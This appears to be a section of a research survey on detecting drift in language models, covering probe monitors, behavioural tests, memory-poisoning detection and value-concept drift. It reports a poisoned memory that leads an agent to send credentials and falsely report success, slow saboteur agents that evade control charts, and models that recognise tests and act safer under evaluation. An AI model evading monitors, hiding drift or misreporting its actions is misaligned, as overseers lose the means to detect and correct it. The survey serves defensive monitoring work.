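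In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) report results that form a crossed comparison. They trained *probes*, small classifiers whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Each probe used the first 128 tokens of a solution to a maths problem to predict whether the final answer would be correct. The scores are AUCs in percent, where 50 is chance.

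| | Competition problems (as in training) | School problems (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 81.8 | 75.3 |
| Different model | 78.0 | 70.5 |

Performance fell by 6.5 points with new problems, 3.8 with a new model, and 11.3 with both. The combined drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops by 1 point, which is within the margin of error. However, the second model was a different model, not an update of the first. The correct labels also changed with the model, because each label recorded whether that model solved the problem.

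### When the labels come from a different source

A third possibility is that the people or models that supply the labels have changed. Bakker and Louizos labeled training data for safety probes with one version of Llama Guard, a model that classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, left successive versions of Llama Guard out of their main comparison because its developers had changed the list of hazards between releases.

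Suppose an old labelling model marks 50 of 1,000 stored conversations as unsafe, and its replacement marks the same 50 and 30 more that fall under a newly added category. A probe that agreed perfectly with the old labels now appears to miss 30 of 80 unsafe conversations. A detector that tracks the probe's errors could raise an alarm, even though neither the conversations nor the monitored model changed.

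Relabelling the stored conversations would reveal the cause. A full comparison would use every combination of old and new inputs, models and labellers, which makes eight. If the labellers are people, two of these are usually impossible, because nobody can find out how last year's labellers would have judged this year's conversations at the time. A frozen labelling model can supply the missing judgements, but it may be bad at judging new kinds of conversation.

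### How often probes go stale

Developers use probes to monitor language models because probes take little compute and can run before the model answers. But a probe relies on the model continuing to represent a category in the same way. Duan (2026) tested whether this holds for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* The probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, high from low stakes, text with personal information from text without it, and unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan calls the probes for this last distinction refusal probes.

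Duan trained linear probes at six layers of each model, five per layer for each distinction, then froze the probes and updated the models in up to twelve ways. Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The others used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the model. Some of these merged the addition into the model's weights, and one, QLoRA, trained it on a quantized model. This produced 2,520 test cells, each a combination of model, probe, layer and update. A large drop is a fall in AUC of at least 0.05.

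| Update | Cells | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization aims to leave a model's outputs unchanged, and it mostly left the model's internal representations readable too. Training had a much larger effect. Duan considers QLoRA especially damaging, but QLoRA was used only for safety training, while the LoRA averages also include general and privacy training. Comparing the averages therefore does not isolate the effect of quantizing the model before training.

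The share of cells with large drops also varied by type of probe. It was 57% for privacy, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. These figures include quantization, which caused only 16 large drops, so at least 344 (82%) of the 420 privacy cells where the model received further training had a large drop. The privacy rate may be high partly because some of the updates trained the models to remove personal information.

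In most cases, the information was still there. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. This requires new labels, so Duan also tried a repair without them. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a map $A$ that turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones:

$$A\,f_{new}(x) \approx f_{old}(x).$$

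The old probe is then applied to $A\,f_{new}(x)$. In a separate set of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair only had to recover half of the lost AUC, but the average recovery was much higher. Realignment brought the privacy probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, back to an AUC of about 0.86, the same as before the updates. Maps fitted to wrongly paired prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

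### A good ranking with a broken threshold

AUC measures only whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, but a monitor also needs a threshold. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every prompt's score by 1.3, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the monitor now flags 15% of harmless prompts.

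Shire and Kim found changes of this size in practice. They trained probes to flag harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and kept both fixed while replacing the underlying model with a later public version. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the test where it fell by more than half, the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. No AUC changed by more than 0.006, so all 18 probes would have passed Duan's criteria.

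Most of the failures came from the first nine tests, which mainly compared pretrained models with versions trained to follow instructions. Only three of the nine tests on later updates failed. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

Realignment did not reliably fix the thresholds. With one common kind of map, the false-flag rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. Maps fitted by the Procrustes method did better but failed in 13 of 27. A simpler repair is to score stored harmless prompts with the new model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the first nine tests, this brought the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. However, the reset returns the rate to 1% whatever caused it to change. If the new model now treats a kind of harmless request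 as harmful, the reset hides this change and may let more harmful prompts through.

### Moved or lost

Probes can fail quickly while a model is still training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026) reports experiments on small language models in which probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Probes also failed when moved between models trained from different random starting points. In all nine cases tested, a linear map with a constant shift, fitted to about 7,000 unlabeled pairs of activations, restored the probes' original performance. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the representations had also stretched or skewed.

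A rotation by itself may do little harm to a probe, so the angle a concept has turned is a poor guide to whether its probe still works. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) measured the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts before and after distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs. The direction turned by 30° to 35°, but the old probes' AUC changed by at most 0.011. A probe pointing 30° away from the best direction still picks up $\cos 30°$, or 87%, of the separation along the best direction.

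Information can also disappear from a model's activations. Dingeto trained a small model with an extra objective that kept certain words readable from its activations, then continued training without that objective. Dingeto trained new probes at each stage to rule out stale ones. Their accuracy at identifying a nearby word from 64 candidates fell from 99% to 32% within 250 steps and to 17% after 2,000. Probes on a model that never had the extra objective scored between 12% and 15%. Realigning an old probe could not have helped, because even new probes mostly failed to identify the words.

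Training a new probe can thus tell the two cases apart. If the old probe fails and the new one works, the information has moved. If both fail, the information is gone, or at least that kind of probe can no longer detect it.

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, studied the same question in image classifiers that learned one set of categories after another. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first five categories fell from 93% to 67% after the network learned five more. To look inside the network, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks its activations into many features that are each active for only some images. These features often correspond to recognizable patterns, such as fur, and Filus and colleagues treated them as stand-ins for concepts. They sorted the features that had been active into five groups:

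- **Retained:** still active after the new training.
- **Seemingly deleted:** no longer active when read in the old way.
- **Recovered:** active again after a linear map aligns the new activations with the old ones.
- **Decodable:** not recovered by the map, but a new classifier can still predict when the feature would have been active.
- **Lost:** neither recovered nor decodable.

Many seemingly deleted features came back after alignment, and the map restored most of the lost accuracy on the old categories. Over ten successive sets of categories, features became steadily harder to decode with ordinary training, but barely harder with a method that trains the network to preserve its earlier outputs.

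Filus and colleagues classified no features as lost, but they counted a feature as decodable, and so not lost, if its classifier had any F1 score above zero. If a feature is active in 10% of images, a classifier that randomly labels 10% of images as having it gets an F1 score of about 0.1. The steady decline in decodability is therefore better evidence about forgetting than the absence of lost features.

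### Coordinates that survive an update

Instead of repairing a probe after each update, Bakker and Louizos tried to build one that does not depend on a particular model's coordinates. They chose a few hundred fixed examples, called anchors, and described each input by how far its activations are from those of every anchor:

$$r(x) = \big[\,s(h(x), h(a_1)),\; \dots,\; s(h(x), h(a_k))\,\big].$$

Here $h(x)$ is the vector of activations for input $x$, $a_1$ to $a_k$ are the anchors, and $s$ is the angle between two vectors. If an update rotates every vector together, these angles stay the same. The list also has the same length for every model, so a probe trained on one model can be applied to another. The main version joins the activations from several or all layers into one vector before computing the angles.

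After Qwen2.5-7B was trained further on refusals, ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 8.1 points of AUC, and the multi-layer anchored probes lost 0.1 to 1.2. On a 3B model, the ordinary probes lost 8.0 to 9.8 points and the anchored probes lost 3.3 to 4.2.

Much of this improvement may come from combining layers rather than from the stable angles. In these tests, Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' activations from the old model, so a rotation of the new model would have changed the angles. When they recomputed the anchors with the new model, which should cancel a rotation, the multi-layer probes did about as well or worse. Anchored probes that used a single layer lost more than ordinary probes on the 7B model.

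These probes can also fail when applied to a different model. The probe that predicted correct maths answers scored 52.4, close to chance, on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B scored 78.7, so the model did represent the information, but in a form the transferred probe could not detect.

### Following a concept through training

In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) measure how a model's representation of a concept changes during training. For each concept, they run a fixed set of examples through the model and compute the average direction of the activations, their spread around that direction, and the range of their lengths. They repeat this at later checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model.

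The pattern depended on the type of training. Training the image model CLIP from scratch changed directions in every layer measured. When an existing model learned to answer questions about images through reinforcement learning, the directions changed mainly in the final layer, by about 13° on average. In a third model, trained on maths problems, most concepts barely changed. One exception was the word "minute", whose examples became more tightly grouped in the final layer.

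This can help show where to look after an update, but it does not find a concept's boundary. The fitted regions contained 94% of held-out examples of their concept, but for pictures they also contained nearly as many examples of other things. Because people chose the examples in advance, the method shows how the model represents cases that people assigned to a category, but not which cases the model would assign to it.

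### What a realigned probe leaves open

Suppose a model has two internal numbers for each message. The first determines whether the model treats the message as harmful, and the second records whether the message is a joke. The old model sets the first number to 1 for any threat. After an update, the model subtracts the second number from the first, so it no longer treats joking threats as harmful. A probe flags a message if the first number is above 0.5.

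| Message | Old activations | New activations | Old probe on new model | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Joke | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| Serious threat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Joking threat | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

A linear map can recover the old activations exactly by adding the second number to the first. This is a perfect repair by Duan's standard, because the probe again separates threats from everything else. But the model now lets joking threats through while the probe classifies them as harmful, so the realigned probe detects the old concept and not the new one the model uses.

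Without realignment, the probe would have missed the joking threats, a sign that the concept had changed. However, a harmless rotation can also make a probe miss them, so the failure alone does not prove such a change. Dingeto makes the related point that realignment restores access to what a model stores but does not show that the stored content is right. A model may also store information without using it. In one of Dingeto's tests, altering the activations that carried the readable content barely affected the model's behaviour.

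A stable probe can also mislead. Duan's refusal probes changed little even after training aimed at refusals. These probes distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones, and a model can keep representing that distinction while changing how it responds.

An overall score can also hide a change at the edge of a concept. If joking threats make up 1% of harmful prompts and a previously perfect probe starts ranking all of them below every harmless prompt, its AUC falls only from 1 to 0.99. Detecting such a change requires a reference set with enough joking threats to score separately, and a check of how the model responds to them as well as the probe's scores.

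## Detecting drift in the behaviour of deployed language models

Most organizations that use a language model can't read its activations, so they have to judge it by its replies. To apply drift detection, they first need to turn those replies into numbers.

### Scoring interactions as a stream

Suppose a company runs a support assistant on a language model. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, records each interaction as

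$$X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t),$$

where $P_t$ is the prompt with its context, $R_t$ is the reply, and $U_t$ is any feedback that follows, such as a correction from the user. A scoring rule turns the interaction into a number $Z_t$, for example 1 if the assistant refused the request and 0 if it didn't. The monitor combines the scores so far into a statistic $W_t$, such as a CUSUM sum, and raises an alarm at the first moment when

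$$W_t(Z_1, \dots, Z_t) > b.$$

The company sets the threshold $b$ to limit false alarms. The score could instead track unsafe answers, wrong answers or human corrections. After an alarm, the company might audit the system, switch to a fallback or suspend a feature.

Xie argues for sequential monitoring because a test before release covers only one moment. After release, the users, their prompts, the documents the system retrieves, its tools and the model itself can change. Xie proposes a framework but reports no experiments.

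Interactions also influence one another. Users rephrase refused requests, and an agent's tools feed earlier outputs into later prompts. It is therefore hard to justify the exchangeability that conformal tests require.

Dependence between replies can make even a simple alarm unreliable. Suppose the assistant normally refuses 5% of requests, and the monitor raises an alarm if the refusal rate in 1,000 replies exceeds about 7.1%, which is three standard errors above normal. If the replies are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.2%. But suppose the replies come from 100 conversations of ten replies each, and the assistant refuses either everything in a conversation or nothing. There are then only 100 independent observations, and the chance of a false alarm rises to about 13%. Scoring whole conversations would solve this problem, but not if users also shared tricks for getting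 around refusals, because separate conversations would then be dependent too.

### When the baseline has to move

A monitor also needs a baseline, and the normal behaviour of agents that learn from each other keeps changing. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted the factory control chart to this case. At each step, their method asks every agent the same questions and measures how much the replies differ between agents and over time. It reduces these differences to one number for the whole system. An alarm follows if that number falls outside

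$$\hat{\mu} \pm k\hat{\sigma},$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation over a reference window and $k$ is usually 2 or 3.

In a simulation, five agents running on GPT-4o-mini answered 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed from time to time, and agents could learn the new answers by asking each other. The chart raised repeated alarms when its baseline was fixed at steps 100 to 300, although no agent was misbehaving. When the baseline moved to cover the latest 200 steps, the system mostly stayed within the limits.

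Helm and colleagues then had one agent sabotage the others by answering them with a fixed phrase up to 75% of the time. The moving chart clearly detected the sabotage when it reached full strength within 10 steps. When the buildup took 800 steps, the chart mostly stayed within its limits, while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell and stayed lower.

A moving baseline misses slow change because the change enters the baseline. Suppose the monitored number rises by 0.005 standard deviations per step. The average of the latest 200 values lags about 100 steps behind, so the newest value is only about half a standard deviation above it. The gap is still that small after 2,000 steps, when the number has risen by ten standard deviations. CUSUM has the same problem if it takes its baseline from recent data.

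Helm and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, enough saboteurs acting slowly enough can shift the system by any amount up to a limit while triggering almost no extra alarms. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and catch every saboteur. One of their assumptions, that scores are independent when nothing is wrong, does not hold in their own simulation. They also computed the charts using data from the whole run, so a live version would need further work.

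The dilemma is smaller for questions whose correct answers should not change, because any lasting change in the replies is worth investigating. Asking a model the same set of these questions on a schedule also keeps the inputs fixed.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, an early comparison of this kind, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. On 1,506 opinion poll questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between versions. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Randomness therefore explains only a small part of the change. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the poll questions in March but only 22.1% in June.

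Some of the largest changes in scores were misleading as measures of skill. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, but the June version called almost every number composite. Half of the test numbers were prime, so any model that did this would score about 50%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. With the marks removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70% between the two versions.

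A stable score can also hide changes. On a medical exam, GPT-4 corrected some old mistakes and made new ones, so its accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points even though 12.2% of its answers changed. A monitor that compares answers question by question would detect more of this change than one that tracks accuracy.

*ChatLog* (2023) ran the same tests on ChatGPT every month. Scores changed notably from March to April and from June to July but were stable between April and May, which fits occasional updates better than gradual drift.

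### An instrument with a stated precision

Comparisons like these don't show how small a change they could detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) addresses this by treating a set of questions like a laboratory scale, which needs checking against itself and against known weights.

Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model declines access or resources its task doesn't need, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question had six paraphrases. A third set contained 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A separate language model classified each reply as aligned or not, and Kaplan measured drift as the change in the percentage of aligned replies.

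The method has four main parts:

- **Paired questions:** Both versions of a model answer the same questions, and the analysis compares their answers question by question. Answers to paraphrases tend to agree, so the confidence intervals treat each question as one unit.
- **A null test:** Each version answers everything twice, and the true difference between the two runs is zero. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. The 95% intervals wrongly indicated a change in two cases, which is what chance predicts.
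- **Known doses:** Kaplan trained copies of a model on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that were subtly harmful. The reference was a copy trained only on correct answers, because even harmless training can change behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests after training on correct advice alone.
- **Bounds on undetected change:** When a comparison finds no drift, the result includes a range that says how large a drift could still be present.

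The smallest drift that a comparison would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors, and a further 0.84 raises the chance of detection to 80%. With 30 questions, this came to about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the aligned answer 95% of the time, and between 6.5 and 11 for models with more varied answers. Halving the smallest detectable drift would take four times as many questions. A better classifier would help little, because most of the noise came from randomness in the models' replies.

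Detecting changes in rare behaviour requires far more data. A test needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with the same reliability.

The classifier need not be perfect or more capable than the model it scores. If it makes the same mistakes before and after an update, they largely cancel in the comparison. However, it will miss a change that appears only in behaviour it cannot recognise.

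### Reasoning hid the drift

Kaplan's main model, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before answering, and users can switch this off. The table shows its drift on the self-interest questions, in percentage points relative to the copy trained on correct advice. The last row shows how far the model's activations moved along a direction associated with seeking power, as a percentage of the movement at a 100% harmful share.

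| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Answers with reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the answers barely changed until the harmful share reached 90%. At 75%, the bound on undetected change was about 3 points in either direction, though this doesn't allow for differences of up to about 3 points between the servers used. With reasoning off, the same copy was 30 points less aligned and gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% when it reasoned first. The bound was therefore fair for the model with reasoning on, but can't be extended to the same weights in another setting.

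In a separate experiment at the 75% share, 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, reducing the measured figure from 21 points to 5. The model's reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, so it did not seem to be planning something harmful and then writing an acceptable answer. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning brings back behaviour from the developer's earlier safety training. Kaplan's experiments don't show which explanation is right.

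The internal readings moved steadily, but a shift in them doesn't by itself show harm. Training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading without making the answers less aligned, and this shift was about twice as large as the extra shift from harmful content. A tester therefore needs a harmlessly trained copy for comparison, as well as access to the model's activations. An outside tester without that access can learn much of the same thing by switching off the model's reasoning, if the provider allows it.

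### Why an overall score missed it

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader test of seven kinds of behaviour with reasoning on. After fully harmful training, the overall share of aligned answers showed no clear drift, falling by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.4). But self-interest had worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline.

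Averaging scores across behaviours dilutes a change that affects only some of them. If scores fall by 18 and 16 points on two of seven equal groups of questions and stay the same on the others, the average falls by $(18 + 16)/7$, or 4.9 points. Small rises in the other groups can hide even that drop. Scoring each group separately avoids the dilution, but each score is noisier because it rests on fewer questions, and running more tests produces more false alarms.

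Choosing the groups that moved most also exaggerates the drift. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the main experiments, and the fall in self-interest was 12 points instead of 18. The study used only two small models and deliberate training, so it doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause such changes, or whether reasoning hides them as well in larger models.

### Drift from stored memories

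An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Many agents save notes about past tasks and retrieve them later, so one bad note can affect every task in which the agent retrieves it. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this memory drift. A scheduled test that starts a copy of the agent without its saved notes would miss it.

A harmful memory may not look suspicious. In one example, an agent that books flights retrieves five memories. One looks odd but has no effect, while another, which looks routine, gives an attacker's address for payments. The agent sends the user's credentials to that address and reports a successful booking.

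To find the responsible memory, DriftGuard replays the task:

1. Return to the moment just before the agent acted.
2. Rewrite one retrieved memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction but keep its useful facts.
3. Run the rest of the task with the original memory and again with the rewritten one.
4. Record whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, stopped a rule violation or let a failed task succeed.
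5. Repeat the comparison three times and take a majority vote on each of the four outcomes.

This takes an extra run for every memory, which is too slow for live use. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a smaller language model to predict the four outcomes from what is known before the agent acts. This model scores each memory as it is retrieved, and the system rewrites those whose highest predicted risk passes a threshold.

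DriftGuard was tested on three collections of memory attacks. With an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna and a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless memories, it caught between 55% and 73% of the harmful ones. Claude Opus 5, prompted with examples, caught between 40% and 56%. In the hardest collection, about 4% of memories were harmful. For every 1,000 memories in that collection, DriftGuard would catch about 23 of 41 harmful ones and flag 96 harmless ones, so about four in five of its alarms would be false. The correct labels came from the same kind of replay that trained the predictor, so the test doesn't measure how well DriftGuard handles harm that the replays miss.

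Removing the record of the agent's actions so far made the predictions worse on all three collections. A note's effect depends on the task, so checking it only when the agent saves it is not enough. Harmful text in a model's context does not always change its behaviour, though. When Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question, the unmodified Qwen model's answers did not measurably drift, although the model more often ran out of space before answering.

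### Models that recognize tests

Fixed questions are useful only if a model treats them as it treats real requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. But in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit of one of its models, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) cites the 43% figure in a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how large these effects were, or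 whether they made the model look safer or less safe.

A change in how often a model recognizes tests can look like drift in its behaviour. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests when it recognizes a test and 10% otherwise, and users' requests never look like tests. If the model starts recognizing more of the tests, its measured compliance rate falls, even though it still complies with 10% of users' harmful requests.

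| | Tests recognized | Compliance in the test | Compliance with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50% | 6.0% | 10% |
| New version, same behaviour | 96% | 2.3% | 10% |
| New version, worse behaviour | 96% | 2.7% | 20% |

Both new versions appear safer than the old one in tests, but neither is safer for users, and one is twice as likely to comply with their harmful requests. Asking more test questions would only make the misleading result more precise. Betting tests and confidence sequences that stay valid under continuous checking would have the same problem, because they also use only the test replies.

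Kaplan looked for signs of this problem. Two AI judges gave the questions an average rating of 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test, but drift was no smaller on the self-interest questions that looked most like tests than on the others. This is only weak reassurance, because Kaplan had no real user requests for comparison and did not study models that deliberately hide drift.

The benchmark *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models recognize tests and how recognizable particular tests are. A developer could use it to find and replace the questions that models most easily recognize as tests. Kaplan suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use. This makes them harder to recognize, but the inputs are no longer fixed, so both versions of the model would have to answer the same fresh sample.

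## Which techniques carry over to the concepts AI values depend on

A clinic gives an AI assistant access to its patient records and tells it to share a record with outsiders only if the patient consents. At first, the assistant writes to the patient and waits for a yes. A few updates later, it sends the same letter but counts two weeks of silence as a yes. The rule has not changed, and the assistant can still recite it, but the assistant now applies "consent" to different cases. Patients have lost a protection the clinic thinks they still have.

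In stream terms, each case is an input $X$, made up of the request, the record and whatever the patient said or did. The label $Y$ is whether the patient consented. The learner is the whole assistant, including its model, instructions, saved notes and tools, since a change in any of these can change its verdicts. If $f_t(X)$ is the assistant's verdict at time $t$ and $g_t(X)$ is the verdict of the people the clinic trusts to judge, the error rate is

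$$e_t = P_t\big(f_t(X) \neq g_t(X)\big).$$

If insurers start asking for records, the mix of cases changes, which is virtual drift. If a new law says that silence is not consent, the correct labels change, which is real drift. In the example, only the assistant changed. This is learner drift, which standard stream methods leave out. A crossed comparison can distinguish learner drift from a new mix of cases if the clinic judges all the cases by the same standard.

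A spam filter can get its labels from its user, who is the authority on which emails they want, but the clinic has no such convenient source. A receptionist who wants records sent quickly may rate the assistant highly for treating silence as consent, and the patient may never find out. The clinic therefore has to appoint people to label cases, including ones that nobody has complained about.

The assistant's own records cannot always replace these judgements. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two runs leave identical records but only one has departed from its goal, a monitor that reads only those records must be wrong about one of them. That would happen here if the assistant logged "consent obtained" both when a patient said yes and when a patient didn't reply. More monitors reading the same log would not help, so someone would have to read the patients'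 replies or ask the patients.

### What each family of techniques needs

| Family | What it needs | Does the clinic have it? | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-based detectors | Trusted verdicts on a regular sample of cases | Only if it pays people to review cases | Tests with fixed questions have found deliberately induced drift |
| Label-free tests | Cases, replies or activations | Yes, except that activations require access to the model | Tried with probes and in a simulation of several agents |
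| Continuous tests | Scores that meet the test's assumptions, usually based on labels | Partly | Tried on a model's answers to questions, but only argued for value concepts |
| Localization and explanation | Enough cases of each kind, with labels if only the correct verdicts changed | For common kinds of case | Replays have traced harmful actions to saved notes; use on value concepts is only argued |
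| Word-change measures | Many texts from two periods | Yes, for public writing about consent | Tried on human writing about harm, which doesn't show how an AI system judges cases |
| Windows and ensembles | Recent labels that are more reliable than old ones | Often not | Only argued for value concepts |

Error-based detectors carry over most directly. To detect learner drift, the clinic can also keep a set of past cases with trusted verdicts and run every new version of the assistant on it. Kaplan detected shifts of a few percentage points by comparing versions on fixed questions.

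Even an unlabelled reference set shows whether a model's answers have changed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude models gave the same answers to 97.5% to 98.8% of identical prompts repeated two to four weeks later. A GPT model repeated only 85.6% of its answers within days, so each model needs its own baseline for normal variation. In another test, one component of a model's bias in moral judgements halved in seven weeks, although the recorded model name stayed the same.

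Label-free tests can show that something changed, but not whether the change is harmful. If the assistant starts reporting consent in 85% of cases instead of 60%, it may have lowered its standard, or the clinic may have written a clearer letter. The size of a change inside the model does not show whether it is harmful either. *Safety Anchor* (2026) describes a test in which training restored a model's harmful capabilities while moving its internal representations less than harmless training did. A probe for consent might be more informative, but Duan's results mean the clinic should recheck it after any fine-tuning.

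Continuous tests could limit false alarms, but they assume that scores are independent. Requests for one family's records, or a batch of requests from one insurer, may break that assumption.

Explanation methods might make drift easier for reviewers to judge. Stępka and Stefanowski track over time which change to a group of inputs would reverse a classifier's answer. The clinic's assistant, for example, might at first switch from "no consent" to "consent" when the patient writes yes, and later switch when two weeks pass. A privacy officer could evaluate that difference much more easily than a rise in an error rate. But the method was tested on well-separated groups, which real consent cases may not form.

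Word-change measures have detected the broadening of concepts through concept creep, and the clinic could use them to detect possible changes in public ideas of consent. Signs of change would be a reason to review the reference set.

Few of these techniques have been tested in live use, even for ordinary monitoring. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine of the 78 evaluated theirs in live production, and 45 included no formal evaluation.

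### The cost of trusted labels

Suppose the assistant used to disagree with trusted judgements in 4% of cases, and the clinic wants to know if that has risen to 6%. It compares two independent windows of cases, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of labelled cases needed in each window is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0384+0.0564)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}860.$$

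The two windows need 3,720 cases in total. If three people judge each case and each spend two minutes on it, the work takes about 370 hours. Both figures assume that the combined verdicts are always right. If 5% of the verdicts are wrong at random, the measured rates become 8.6% and 10.4%, and the clinic needs about 8,320 cases in total.

Detecting learner drift takes fewer labels with a reference set, because both versions of the assistant judge the same cases and each case needs a label only once. The clinic needs about 390 labelled cases if the new version repeats all the old mistakes and adds new ones, and about 1,900 if the two versions make unrelated mistakes. But a fixed set can't show how the assistant handles kinds of cases that appeared after the clinic assembled the set, so the clinic still has to label some new ones.

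An AI judge could reduce the cost if a small sample judged by humans were used to correct its bias. If the clinic relied on the AI judge alone, it could miss an update that changed the assistant and the judge in the same way.

Detecting a change in the rate of rare errors takes far more labels. Distinguishing an error rate of 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500 labeled cases per window. If each error exposes a patient's medical history, about 47 patients would be harmed per window at the higher rate. For actions this serious, checking each one in advance makes more sense than estimating an error rate afterwards. Li and colleagues recommend checks before irreversible actions.

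Rare cases are also hard to find. If consent is in doubt in only one request in 1,000, finding 1,860 such cases by random search would mean checking about 1.9 million requests. The clinic could ask the assistant to flag the doubtful ones, but if it now treats silence as consent, it may fail to flag requests where the patient hasn't replied, which are the cases affected by the drift.

The clinic should also score small groups separately, such as patients with dementia, because the overall error rate could stay low despite a complete failure on one of them. This only catches failures in groups that someone thinks to check.

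### Following feedback or keeping a fixed standard

Adaptive methods that treat the newest labels as correct could make the assistant's drift permanent. If the clinic retrained its assistant on approvals from staff who like fast answers, the assistant would learn that silence is enough. Its error rate measured against those approvals would fall, so the drift would look like an improvement.

An AI system can also change the people who supply its feedback. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. Their judgements moved in the intended direction, towards strictness or leniency, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Participants did not realize that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The results show that a sincere label can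 still partly reflect an AI system's influence, but the study was small and the persuasion deliberate, so they don't establish how much ordinary use changes people's values.

These are reasons to keep a fixed standard, but the standard can become wrong. If a new law requires a written yes, a reference set that accepts silence as consent would count lawful behaviour as an error. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) argues that specifying values becomes dangerous when the specification stops responding to the activity it governs. *Culture in the Code* (2026) raises a similar concern about training on historical data, which records what people expressed under conditions that may no longer exist. It also cites an argument that a metric may capture a value as it is now but stop that value from developing.

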